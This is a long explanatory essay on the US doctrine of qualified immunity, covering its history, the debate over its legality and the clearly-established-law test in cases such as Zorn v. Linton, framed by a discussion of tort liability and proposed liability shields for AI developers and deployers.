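# Qualified immunity and liability shields for AI developers and deployers

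## Suing officials and suing companies: the basic rules

Qualified immunity is a rule of United States law that protects public officials from paying damages for violating someone's constitutional rights, unless earlier court decisions had already made clear that such conduct was unconstitutional. Judges created the rule, and Congress has never written it into a statute. The best-known cases concern police officers, but teachers, social workers and other government employees can also invoke it.

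Qualified immunity is a liability shield, meaning a rule that stops or limits a damages claim that would otherwise succeed. Lawmakers have proposed other shields that could protect developers and deployers of artificial intelligence (AI). A developer trains an AI model and makes it available, as a laboratory does with a language model. A deployer uses an AI system in a product, a service or a decision, as a hospital does when it uses the model to decide which patients to see first. One firm can be both, as when the laboratory runs its own chatbot. The distinction matters in law, and Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, works out the liability standards for developers and deployers separately.

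### What a damages suit is for

Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay to the person the defendant wronged, and they are mainly meant to compensate that person. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), two Chicago pupils sued school officials for suspending them without a fair procedure. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the suspensions had violated the pupils' constitutional right to due process. The appeals court thought they should get substantial damages for that alone, even if they had deserved the suspensions and could prove no injury. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a plaintiff who proves a violation but no actual injury gets only nominal damages, a token sum. In *Memphis v. Stachura* (1986), the Court added that a jury may not award extra money for the abstract importance of a right.

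Having to pay also gives people a reason to take care. In *Carey*, the justices treated this deterrence as a by-product of compensation. They saw no evidence that Congress wanted a stronger deterrent than compensatory damages themselves, though they left open the possibility of punitive damages, which a court adds to punish. Writers on company liability tend to give deterrence more weight. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey explains that, under this theory, a producer that expects to pay for injuries will test its product and add precautions as long as each one costs less than the damages it averts.

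Lawsuits also bring facts to light. After someone files a complaint, each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, in a stage called discovery. Joanna Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, argued that organisations can learn valuable things about their own conduct from the suits against them. Sharkey makes a similar case for products, using the example of prescription drugs. The federal regulator has limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs on the market, manufacturers know more about their drugs than it does, and injury suits uncover hazards that clinical trials missed before approval.

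This third purpose is the least secure. An organisation learns from lawsuits only if the information reaches people who can act on it, and *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, a study of police departments, found that many tried to collect this information but failed because of technical faults, staff error or sabotage. Departments with working systems did use it to make misconduct less likely. Schwartz (2012) acknowledged in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* that even this information covers only a small number of allegations, is skewed by the adversarial process, and may arrive years after the event.

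Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the prospect of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A firm that looks for a danger and finds it has produced evidence for a future plaintiff. This objection limits how far Sharkey's drug example applies to AI, though it doesn't refute her argument. Drug makers must run trials, and must revise their labels when evidence of a serious hazard appears, whether or not anybody sues, so they can't stay ignorant by choosing not to look. Where no regulator requires firms to investigate, lawsuits may reveal what a firm already knows while discouraging it from learning more.

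### Suing an official

Most suits against state and local officials for violating federal rights rest on one sentence of an 1871 statute, now known as Section 1983. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* provides that "every person" who deprives someone of federal rights "under color of" state law "shall be liable to the party injured". Acting under color of state law means, roughly, using the authority that a state or local government confers. The sentence limits court orders against judges but does not mention immunity from damages, which courts later read into it.

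A recent case shows the steps in a suit against an official. In January 2015 protesters held a sit-in at the Vermont capitol and refused to leave at closing time. Police sergeant Jacob Zorn bent the arm of one protester, Shela Linton, behind her back, put pressure on her wrist and lifted her to her feet. Linton filed a complaint under Section 1983 that named Zorn, an official acting with state authority, and identified a federal right, the Fourth Amendment's protection against excessive force. Zorn could have asked the judge to dismiss the case on the complaint alone. Instead, he moved for summary judgment after discovery. This is a ruling without trial, in which the judge must view disputed facts in the plaintiff's favour. If Linton had got past that point, a jury would have decided whether the force was excessive and, if so, how much to award her for her injuries.

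The trial judge found that Zorn had qualified immunity, but an appeals court disagreed and ordered a jury trial. The Supreme Court ended the case in the sergeant's favour in *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), more than eleven years after the sit-in. Three justices dissented.

Under the rule that decided the case, an official who violates someone's federal rights owes damages only if the conduct violated clearly established law. Law is clearly established if earlier decisions defined it so specifically that every reasonable official would have known the conduct was unlawful.

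A plaintiff must show that the official violated a right and that the right was clearly established at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Policing the Police* (2023), judges may consider these requirements in either order, and the official wins if either is missing. The immunity can therefore bar damages even when the plaintiff can establish a violation of the Constitution, as Alexander Reinert points out in *Everything You Want To Know About Qualified Immunity*. In Linton's case, the majority ruled for Zorn because no earlier decision had condemned sufficiently similar conduct, without deciding whether he had used too much force.

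Suing the government that employs the official is usually not an easy alternative. A city counts as a "person" under Section 1983, but it isn't liable merely because its employee injured someone. Schwartz (2025), in *Monell's Untapped Potential*, ranks the standard for suing cities among the most difficult hurdles in this kind of litigation. A private company, by contrast, is ordinarily liable for its employees' negligence at work.

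### Suing a company

Someone injured by a company can sue without a special statute, usually under state tort law, the mostly judge-made rules about wrongful injury. The most general tort claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

Duty is easiest to establish when the harm is physical. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a nonbinding summary of the law that courts often follow, presumes that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes others reasonable care, including people who bought nothing from them. Duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. He argues that the customer would have no claim against the developer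 under existing negligence law, because the developer had no duty to guard against that kind of loss.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and there is a well-known piece of arithmetic for it. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, traces the *Restatement*'s definition to a formula that Judge Learned Hand used in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

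B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safety filter would cost a developer $2 million, and leaving it out creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of injuries worth $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so omitting the filter is negligent. At a cost of $8 million it would not be. Real juries rarely have such figures, and the *Restatement* treats these quantities as the primary factors to weigh and not as a calculation that settles the case.

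P and L are the likelihood and severity that a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time. Harm is foreseeable if it is of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected might happen. For example, anyone who thought about a company's chatbot for medical questions about medicines would expect that it might sometimes give the wrong dose and that a user might follow the advice. If a parent does so and a child falls ill, the harm was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted that particular child or drug. It was foreseeable even if none of the company's staff thought about it. As Zipursky explains, the test is what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is.

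Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the careless conduct, and that it resulted from the risks that made the conduct careless. In the textbook example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was negligent, and the foot would not have been injured otherwise, but he isn't liable for the injury. His conduct was careless because the gun might fire, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Similarly, the medicine chatbot's maker is liable for the poisoning but not for a parent who trips on the stairs while reading the answer.

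Factual causation can be harder to establish when AI is involved. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) observes that legal scholars have largely avoided the issue because it is extremely hard to tell whether AI caused a given accident. She divides the risks into systems that pursue goals other than those people gave them, systems that malfunction, and systems that work as planned for someone with malicious intent. The last category fits most easily into existing law, as an intentional wrong or negligence.

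Damage, finally, means that the plaintiff suffered an actual injury, of a kind that money can at least roughly measure.

Negligence depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm, whereas qualified immunity depends on earlier court decisions, not on how likely the harm was. Zorn told Linton that he would use "more pain compliance" if she did not stand up, so he intended her pain as well as foreseeing it, but that did not settle whether he owed her damages. The parent in the chatbot example, by contrast, does not need to find an earlier judgment against a chatbot that gave a wrong dose. Juries normally decide whether a company took reasonable care, but immunity kept Linton's case from reaching one. Zipursky reports that the *Restatement*'s drafters wanted to leave foreseeability to juries because judges had been using "unforeseeable" as a ground for ruling that no duty existed.

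Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. In a strict liability claim over a defective product, the plaintiff must generally prove that the defendant sold the product commercially, that the product had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). The defect can lie in how the product was made, in its design, or in missing warnings or instructions. Sharkey's example of a manufacturing defect is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The bottler pays even if it ran its factory carefully, because it is better placed than the customer to prevent such accidents, it can spread the cost through insurance or prices, and the customer has little hope of proving what went wrong on the assembly line.

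Strict liability is less strict than its name suggests, though. For design defects, most courts have the jury weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and for warnings they apply a reasonableness test. Both tests are close to negligence. The injury suits over chatbots that the Congressional Research Service describes mainly allege bad design and inadequate warnings, so for them the practical difference between strict liability and negligence may be modest.

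Whether software is a product is also unsettled. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product for claims about features such as its alleged lack of age checks, but dismissed the parts of the product liability claim that rested on the chatbot's words. The court also let claims proceed against Google as the maker of a component, the language model that allegedly powered the chatbot.

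### Five ways to block or shrink a claim

Tort liability applies unless a law provides otherwise. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls it "an ambient legal phenomenon". Laws can create several kinds of exceptions, which people often confuse in public debate.

| Rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Protects a class of defendants or activities from a type of claim | Section 230, a federal statute, shields website owners from liability for what their users post, as Hyperdimensional notes |
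| Defence | Gives a defendant grounds to defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed | A carmaker proves that an injured driver sued after the legal deadline |
| Safe harbour | Protects a defendant that has met stated conditions | A statute frees a developer from certain claims if it has published a safety protocol |
| Damages cap | Lets the claim succeed but limits the sum | A 2026 Florida bill, which Ramakrishnan cites, proposed letting minors sue companion-chatbot operators for up to $10,000 per violation |
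| Preemption | Removes a claim under state law because federal law displaces it | Two courts held that the Medicare statute displaced state consumer-protection claims over health plans' use of AI, the Congressional Research Service reports |

Qualified immunity has features of both a defence and an immunity. The official raises it as a defence against a particular claim, but when it applies, it spares the official the burden of litigation as well as damages, as an immunity does. Judges and prosecutors have a stronger, absolute immunity for their official work, which doesn't depend on whether the law was clear.

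A defendant has to do something to earn a safe harbour. Qualified immunity depends instead on what courts have already decided, so an officer cannot earn it by training harder or keeping better records. The need to earn protection is presumably part of why safe harbours appeal to people who want both innovation and precaution. A panel discussion summarised in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) included them among six tools for governing AI. How much precaution a safe harbour encourages depends on its conditions. If it only requires a developer to publish a safety protocol, the developer can qualify without following the protocol.

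Preemption, by contrast, can bar one claim without barring related ones. The courts that dismissed the consumer-protection claims against the Medicare plans allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed. Legislatures can also remove a defence. A California statute bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

When any of these rules blocks a claim for foreseeable harm, someone still bears the loss, perhaps the injured person, an employer or a public budget. The defendant may become less careful, unless something other than lawsuits was keeping it careful. Documents that would have come out in discovery may stay private. American courts have applied one such rule to public officials for decades, and researchers have measured much of what followed. The question for legislators is whether any of those findings help predict the effects of shielding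 companies, which sell what they make and can often study a risk for months before taking it.

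## How courts created qualified immunity and changed its reasons

Congress passed what is now Section 1983 in April 1871, as the first section of the Ku Klux Act. A month earlier, President Grant had warned that life and property were insecure in some states and that the state authorities could not correct this. Members of Congress also had a report of nearly 600 pages on the Ku Klux Klan. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), the section gave people a claim against those who represented a state and were unable or unwilling to enforce its laws, not against Klansmen.

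Until then, people had raised constitutional complaints through ordinary tort suits. *Is Qualified Immunity Unlawful?* (Baude, 2018) gives the example of a merchant who sues a military officer for trespass, demanding $100,000 for the horses, mules and wagons the officer took. The officer answers that his orders gave him the right to take them, and the merchant replies that the Constitution made those orders void, which removes the officer's defence. The 1871 Act let plaintiffs sue for the constitutional violation itself, without a tort claim.

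The Act's original wording, like today's, did not mention immunity. Representative Arthur of Kentucky, who opposed the bill, complained that a sheriff "as pure in duty as a saint" would be liable "for a mere error of judgment". Opponents tend to exaggerate what a bill will do, so his speech is weak evidence of what its supporters intended, but it shows that Congress heard the objection before it passed the Act.

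In *Myers v. Anderson* (1915), the Supreme Court rejected a good-faith defence from election officials who had enforced a state law that violated the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting. The officials argued that they owed nothing if they had honestly believed the law valid. The justices answered, in little more than a line, that the terms of the statute the officials were sued under ruled out this argument. Baude sees two possible readings. The justices may have thought that the text allowed no unwritten defences, or they may have agreed with the trial court that anyone who enforces a void law does so at his own risk.

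Section 1983 was still of little use against ordinary police abuse, because officers could argue that it didn't cover illegal conduct. In *Monroe*, thirteen Chicago police officers allegedly broke into a Black family's home early in the morning, made the parents and children stand naked in the living room, and ransacked every room. They then held the father for ten hours over a two-day-old murder without taking him before a magistrate. The officers replied that Illinois law forbade this, so they could not have acted "under color of" state law. Two lower courts dismissed the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it. The Court held that an official who misuses power that the state gave him acts under color of state law even if the state prohibits what he did. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the officers specifically intended to violate their rights. The Court also held that the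 family could not sue the city, which left the individual officers as the only possible defendants until the Court later abandoned that position.

### A defence for arrests becomes a defence for officials

The case that introduced the immunity began in the same year as *Monroe*. Fifteen Black and white Episcopal clergymen entered the "white only" waiting room of a bus terminal in Jackson, Mississippi. Police arrested them under a state law against refusing to move on when a breach of the peace might follow, and a local judge gave each of them four months in jail and a $200 fine. After a higher court threw out the case against one and the city dropped the rest, the clergymen sued the officers and the judge. By then the Supreme Court had held the Mississippi law unconstitutional on similar facts. The appeals court held that the officers had a defence under Mississippi tort law if they had reasonably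 believed the arrests lawful, but it thought *Monroe* ruled out that defence under Section 1983.

In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court gave police officers sued under Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute, the same defence they had against common-law claims of false arrest. An officer who arrests someone with probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, isn't liable for false arrest merely because the suspect turns out to be innocent. The Court thought the same consideration "would seem to require" excusing an officer who enforces a statute that he reasonably believes valid and that a court later strikes down, though it conceded that this was "not entirely free from doubt". It added that *Monroe v. Pape* (1961) did not rule out the defence, because nobody in that case had raised an immunity.

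The new defence was narrow. It concerned arrests and depended on what the officers had honestly and reasonably believed. The police testified that an angry crowd had followed the clergymen in, but the clergymen testified that there was no crowd. Instead of ruling for the officers, the Court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whom to believe.

The Court relied on the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. But for the basic rule about arrests it cited fairly recent sources, a 1950 decision, a 1956 treatise and the 1965 *Restatement*, which could not show what Congress took for granted in 1871. The judge in the case had a much stronger historical claim to immunity, because judges had long had absolute immunity for their judicial acts. The justices presumed that Congress would have said so if it had meant to abolish that immunity.

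Seven years later, in *Scheuer v. Rhodes* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the defence from arrests to executive action in general. The estates of three students who died in the Kent State University shootings of 1970 had sued Ohio's governor, officers of its National Guard and the university's president. The Court refused these officials absolute immunity but allowed them a qualified one, whose extent varied with the discretion and responsibilities of the office. To qualify, an official needed reasonable grounds for what he believed at the time and had to believe it in good faith. The Court relied less on the tort of false arrest than on how governments work. It reasoned that an official who fails to make a needed decision also fails in his duty, and that it was better to risk some error and injury than to have officials who would not act.

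*Wood v. Strickland* (1975) extended the immunity to school board members. An Arkansas board had expelled several girls over malt liquor in the punch at a school event. The trial judge ruled that the board members were not liable unless they had acted out of ill will, while the appeals court asked only whether their conduct was objectively in good faith. The U.S. Supreme Court combined the two tests. A board member lost the immunity if he knew, or reasonably should have known, that he was violating the student's rights, or if he acted with a malicious intention to cause harm, even if the law was uncertain.

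In *Wood*, the Court wrote that "absent legislative guidance" it was relying on both the common law and "strong public-policy reasons". It cited ten state decisions for a tradition of protecting school officials, but only one, from 1854, is older than the 1871 Act. Its policy argument was that most board members were elected and earned little or nothing for the work, so the prospect of paying damages might discourage good candidates. The Court limited its holding to "the specific context of school discipline", but its later opinions quoted the test as the general standard for officials.

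### Dropping the official's state of mind

The rule that decided Shela Linton's case dates from 1982. Two former White House aides, Harlow and Butterfield, faced a damages suit and asked for absolute immunity. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harlow v. Fitzgerald*, the justices refused, but they rewrote the qualified kind. Suits against officials had costs even when the official was innocent, and the opinion listed four:

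- the expense of litigation;
- the diversion of officials' energy from public business;
- the discouragement of able people from taking public office;
- the danger that fear of suits would make officials timid in doing their duties.

Courts and the doctrine's defenders have cited these reasons ever since. The justices had expected qualified immunity to limit such costs by ending weak suits early, but the good-faith test made that harder. The parties can nearly always dispute what an official honestly believed, and that dispute usually rules out summary judgment. A plaintiff who alleged malice could therefore demand documents, question the official's colleagues under oath and often reach a jury.

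So the Court removed the question and held that officials with discretion in their work would owe damages only if they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. A judge can usually decide that by researching the law, and the Court said discovery should wait until then. An official who violated clearly established law could still escape liability by proving that the circumstances were extraordinary and that he neither knew nor should have known the rule.

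The change helped some plaintiffs because an official who violated settled law could no longer claim immunity by showing that he had acted sincerely, though *Wood* had already mostly removed that defense. It hurt plaintiffs whose rights courts had yet to settle, because they could no longer defeat immunity by proving malice. Justice Brennan, in a concurrence that two colleagues joined, read the test as still denying immunity to an official who actually knew he was breaking the law, even if a reasonable person would not have known. He accepted that this might require some discovery into what the official knew. His reading did not prevail. According to *The Case Against Qualified Immunity* (Schwartz, 2018), courts now treat even proof of bad faith as irrelevant.

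*Harlow* concerned federal officials sued directly under the Constitution, so Section 1983 did not apply. The Court acknowledged this in a footnote, and cited its earlier ruling that it would be "untenable" to have one immunity for state officials and another for federal ones. The Court had first read the defence into Section 1983 on the ground that Congress intended it. It then redefined the defence in a case outside that statute, and applied the new version to Section 1983 cases.

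The procedural argument for the change has also weakened. Schwartz cites Justice Kennedy, who wrote in 1992 that later rulings had made it easier for defendants to win summary judgment on questions such as intent. If he was right, judges could dismiss at least some unsupported accusations of malice without a rule that ignores malice.

In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), the Court acknowledged that it had reformulated qualified immunity "along principles not at all embodied in the common law". Yet in 1984 it had said it had no licence to create immunities from Section 1983 because it thought them good policy, and in *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) it again relied on history to explain why officials had protection. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the immunity comes from the law of 1871, it should have the form it had then. If it comes from weighing competing harms, someone has to explain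 why judges may do that weighing under a statute that makes violators liable.

### The dispute over legality

Baude agrees that Section 1983 could allow unwritten defences, just as courts accept self-defence under criminal statutes that never mention it. But he argues that this particular defence did not exist. In an 1804 case, the Supreme Court held the naval captain George Little liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following instructions from the president that went further than the law allowed. Chief Justice Marshall thought that Little had acted with "pure intention" and admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse him from damages. Officials in Little's position could ask Congress to cover the loss, and about 60% of those who asked succeeded, according to a count that Baude cites.

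Good faith mattered in some nineteenth-century suits against officials, but Baude argues that it was part of the definition of particular torts, not a general defence. For instance, someone suing for false arrest had to show that the officer lacked proper grounds. That doesn't mean someone suing over a search or a beating had to show the same. Baude adds that even a good-faith defence would not justify the present rule, which also protects officials who act in bad faith.

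Some of the historical evidence supports the doctrine's defenders. Baude himself says that the pattern of strict liability became more complicated over time, especially where plaintiffs sued for ordinary torts without a constitutional claim. In *Filarsky* the Court quoted an Iowa court's reasoning from 1864, before the Act, that the public benefits when officers who decide on other people's rights can act on their convictions without fear. *Scheuer* reasoned similarly. William Prosser, the leading torts scholar, wrote in 1941 that courts were slowly extending protection to officers who acted in good faith under unconstitutional statutes, but only two of the cases he cited predate 1871, and those two conflict. Defenders can show that the idea existed in 1871, but they have more trouble showing that the rule was so settled that Congress must have assumed it.

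A different reply is that 1871 is the wrong date. *Qualified Immunity and Statutory Interpretation*, a published response to Baude, points out that his conclusion depends on the premise that courts may apply only defences that existed when Congress passed the Act. Without that premise, one could argue that Congress knew tort rules change and expected courts to follow the changes. *Pierson*, with its citations from the 1950s and 1960s, fits this view fairly well. But the Supreme Court has since rejected it and asks whether an immunity was well established in 1871, which is the test Baude applies.

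*Defending Qualified Immunity* concedes much of this, accepting that the traditional legal justifications "wither under scrutiny". Two other justifications remain. One is that *Monroe* read "under color of" too broadly, and the immunity compensates by bringing the statute closer to its proper scope. The other is that officials deserve fair warning. Criminal courts read unclear statutes in the defendant's favour, and by analogy officials shouldn't pay damages for breaking rules that nobody had yet announced. Baude denies both that *Monroe* was a mistake and that a principle of criminal law should govern compensation. The fair-warning argument has moral appeal and recurs in the opinions from *Pierson* onwards. But anyone who offers it as a reading of the statute has to explain why the victim should bear the loss when neither the victim nor the official could have predicted the ruling.

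A more recent argument relies on a clause that is no longer in the statute. The 1871 text made violators liable despite any state law, "custom, or usage of the State to the contrary". The clause disappeared in 1874, when Congress gathered all federal statutes into a single code. Reinert (2023), in *Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation*, argues that the Supreme Court made two mistakes. It presumed that new statutes leave old common-law rules in place, which he says was never a legitimate basis for importing defences into a newly created right. It also overlooked the missing clause, in which Congress had addressed the point. If "law" and "custom" include judge-made state law, the clause overrode any defence that Mississippi's courts would have given the officers in *Pierson*.

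One objection is that Congress enacted the 1874 version, which repealed the original, so courts should apply the law in force. Reinert and several judges have treated the omission as an error. Jaicomo and Nelson (2026), in *Section 1983 (Still) Displaces Qualified Immunity*, say that it was deliberate but changed nothing. Both work at the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against the doctrine. On their account, nineteenth-century legislatures added such clauses because judges tended to bend new statutes to fit existing law, so the clause only reinforced the statute's plain meaning. The three lawyers who drafted the code had to fit seventeen volumes into one and cut wordy phrases throughout. They printed a reference to the 1871 Act in the margin, and Congress spent a year undoing revisions that might have altered the law but kept this one. In 1968, the Supreme Court called the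 loss of a nearly identical clause from a neighbouring statute "immaterial".

This is a good answer to the objection about the omission, but it puts more weight on what the clause originally meant, and the argument may read it too broadly. A clause that displaced every state common-law immunity would seem to displace the immunity of judges and legislators as well, which the Court has treated as secure and which few critics of police immunity set out to abolish. The clause was also never quite lost. Jaicomo and Nelson count at least eleven Supreme Court majority opinions that quote or discuss it, and the clergymen's lawyers cited it in their *Pierson* brief, though the justices did not mention it in their decision.

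Several appeals judges have taken up the argument, but in separate opinions that are not binding. In the best known, from 2023, Judge Don Willett drew attention to Reinert's article. The Cato Institute's *Judge Willett Concurrence Highlights Qualified Immunity's Flawed Foundation* notes that the immunity hardly mattered in that case because the judges had found no violation of rights. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes the doctrine.

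Justice Clarence Thomas raised the historical objection before Reinert's article appeared. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), he wrote that the immunity should match the common law of 1871, that the Court had instead made the kind of "freewheeling" policy choice it claimed to avoid, and that it should reconsider the doctrine in an appropriate case. He repeated his doubts when the Court declined to hear *Baxter v. Bracey*, an appeal by a burglar bitten by a police dog. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas (Dissenting) Further Arguing Against Qualified Immunity* summarises his view that the 1871 Act probably does not authorise the doctrine. His position would not necessarily end all protection, since any defence that existed in 1871 would survive, but Schwartz thinks, based on the evidence, that very little protection would remain.

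### Why the doctrine survives

In 2018, Schwartz counted five sitting justices who had written or joined opinions sympathetic to at least one criticism of the doctrine, but their criticisms differed. Thomas objected to the history. Breyer, joined by Ginsburg, had questioned whether immunity was needed where an employer would pay. Kennedy had questioned whether it was needed to avoid trials, and Sotomayor had questioned its effect on police violence. These objections suggest different reforms, and Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court. Schwartz thinks the Court has stood by the doctrine because the justices fear what would happen to policing and to the courts without it. Baude suggests that they may see the immunity as part of the statute and therefore as something for Congress to change.

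Advocates continue to ask the Court to reconsider qualified immunity. In November 2025, Jaicomo and Bidwell (2025) argued in *Brief of the Institute for Justice as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* that the doctrine "has a false premise". The majority in *Zorn v. Linton* still applied it in 2026 without reconsidering whether it was lawful.

Congress could settle the dispute with a one-sentence amendment, and critics have asked it to. The federal judge Jon Newman called for abolition in 2016. Since the Court decided *Pierson* in 1967, Congress has amended Section 1983 to protect judges from one kind of court order, but the amendment did not mention immunity from damages. That silence is weak evidence of approval, because legislators leave court decisions alone for many reasons, including lack of time and lack of votes. Abolishing the immunity would take a majority in both chambers and,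 normally, the president's signature, while keeping it takes no vote. In *Wood*, the justices treated the lack of guidance from Congress as a reason to work out the immunity themselves.

In fifteen years, courts expanded a defence for police officers who made honest arrests under a statute they thought valid into a defence for nearly every official with discretion, honest or not. No legislature voted on any of the steps. Judges developed most of negligence law in the same way, so such growth is not suspect in itself, but here Congress had already written the rule of liability and the courts wrote an exception to it. If a shield for AI companies began as a statute, legislators would at least have voted on its original terms. Its drafters could still specify which defendants and which claims it covers, because the Court limited its ruling in *Wood* to school discipline and that limit did not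 last.

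## The requirement of an earlier case with similar facts

After *Harlow* removed the official's state of mind from the defence, most suits came to depend on earlier rulings. A plaintiff's lawyer now looks for a decision in which a court held much the same conduct unlawful. The phrase "clearly established" doesn't specify which courts' decisions count or how similar the facts must be.

### Which decisions count

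The earlier decision has to come before the conduct. Police arrested Shela Linton on 8 January 2015, so a ruling from that February could not have helped her, however closely it matched. A Supreme Court ruling is best, but the Court hears few of these cases, so lawyers mostly rely on the federal appeals courts. Most of these courts cover a region called a circuit, and their published decisions bind the trial judges there. The Supreme Court treated such decisions as enough in *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), a suit against Alabama prison guards, as Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) notes in *Estate of Hernandez v. City of Los Angeles*.

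In *Zorn v. Linton*, the Supreme Court assumed, "without deciding", that circuit precedent can clearly establish law. If the Court later held that it cannot, plaintiffs could no longer use most of the decisions they now rely on.

A lawyer with no binding precedent can try to show that courts elsewhere agree, which the Supreme Court calls a "robust consensus of persuasive authority". Justice Sotomayor (2026), dissenting in *Smith v. Kind*, argued that a group of decisions can settle the law even if none has identical facts. A trial judge's ruling carries much less weight, and appeals courts generally don't accept one as proof that the law was clear.

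### How alike the facts must be

In *Anderson v. Creighton* (1987), an FBI agent had searched a family's home without a warrant, looking for a bank robber who wasn't there. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's clear ban on unreasonable searches was too general to defeat immunity, because almost any violation breaks some settled rule if the rule is stated broadly enough. Courts must instead ask whether a reasonable agent with the same information would have realised that this search was unlawful. The Court added that a plaintiff need not show that a court had already held "the very action in question" unlawful.

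Later decisions differ on how similar the earlier case must be. The guards in *Hope* had handcuffed a prisoner to a hitching post in the sun for seven hours, and the Court held that he did not need a precedent with "fundamentally similar" facts. In *Mullenix v. Luna* (2015), a Texas trooper fired from an overpass at a fleeing car and killed the driver, who had threatened to shoot police. The appeals court relied on the rule that officers may not shoot a fugitive who poses too little threat. The Supreme Court reversed because the trooper could not tell from that rule whether this driver posed enough of a threat. Nguyen quotes the Court's explanation that specificity matters especially in force cases, since officers can find it hard to work out how the law applies to the situation they face. The Court therefore asks for the closest factual match in force cases, even though their facts vary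 the most.

Plaintiffs win under this test when the earlier rule is clear enough. In September 2026, a federal appeals court refused immunity to police who had stopped and searched a driver without good reason. According to Reason's *The 5th Circuit rejects qualified immunity for cops who searched a driver* (2026), the judges considered it settled that officers need reasonable suspicion to pull someone over.

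A plaintiff needs no earlier case when the conduct is obviously unlawful. In *Taylor v. Riojas* (2020), Texas guards had kept a prisoner for six days in two filthy cells. The first was covered in faeces, and the second was freezing, with sewage on the floor where he slept naked. The appeals court granted the guards immunity because the law had not been clear about so short a stay. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that no reasonable officer could have thought such treatment permissible.

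Judges disagree about what is obvious, as *Smith v. Kind* shows. Antonio Smith, a prisoner in Green Bay, Wisconsin, was on hunger strike and refused a health check. Officers left him naked for 23 hours in late November in a cell whose vent blew in air at outside temperatures, which ranged from 25 to 57 degrees Fahrenheit (about −4 to 14°C). The appeals court held that a jury could find this cruel and unusual, but granted the officers immunity because it had never found a violation on closely similar facts. Sotomayor listed the precedents the court had passed over. In one, officers left a prisoner naked for longer, five days, in a cell with cool air blowing in. In another, they strip-searched a man in his cell for 15 to 30 minutes in greater cold, at a wind chill of at least 40 below zero.

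In its brief in *Smith v. Kind*, the Cato Institute urged the Supreme Court to hear Smith's appeal, arguing that plaintiffs should not need an earlier case with functionally identical facts when the violation is obvious. The Court declined to hear the appeal in June 2026, over three dissents.

### The wristlock case

Linton had a precedent from the relevant appeals court, which covers Connecticut and Vermont, and it was more than ten years old when police arrested her. In *Amnesty America v. West Hartford* (2004), anti-abortion protesters had chained themselves together in front of a women's centre in Connecticut, and officers removed them by force. The court overturned a ruling for the police and sent the case back for trial. The blog post *Orders from Monday* (2026) notes that Sonia Sotomayor wrote that opinion and later wrote the dissent in Linton's case.

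The same appeals court held in 2025 that *Amnesty America* also settled Linton's case. It read the decision to mean that police use excessive force when they gratuitously inflict pain on a passively resisting protester, for example with a rear wristlock. In this hold, an officer bends a person's wrist behind the back.

Six justices disagreed in an unsigned opinion. The 2004 case involved much more than wristlocks. Officers had rammed one protester's head into a wall, dragged another along the ground, and lifted a third by the wrists and thrown the person to the ground, with no sign that they had warned anyone they would use such force. The 2004 court had not held that any of this was unconstitutional, only that a jury could decide either way. It had also relied on a decision that approved of warning protesters and then using wristlocks to move them. If it had set a rule against "gratuitous"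 pain, the justices thought that rule too general, because it didn't specify what makes force gratuitous. On this view, an officer keeps immunity unless he could have known beforehand, from reading the precedent, that it prohibited his specific conduct.

The dissent described the arrest differently. In its account, Zorn first used the wristlock before he had given any clear order, and he asked Linton to stand only after she cried out. As he lifted her by the wrist, he whispered that "she should have called her legislator". She has permanent damage to her wrist and shoulder. Linton says the officers used no such technique on the other protesters, and Zorn's expert testified that police generally inflict little or no pain in response to passive resistance.

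Sotomayor also argued that the majority had misread her 2004 opinion. The police in Connecticut had allegedly turned to painful holds only after failing to talk the protesters into moving, so those protesters had more notice before the first hold than Linton did. Both sides have a point. Asking people to leave isn't the same as warning them of pain, and Zorn did warn Linton of pain before he used the wristlock to lift her. But he was already hurting her when he gave that warning. If the case depends on a warning between the first and second application of pressure, probably only a precedent with almost the same facts could have satisfied the majority.

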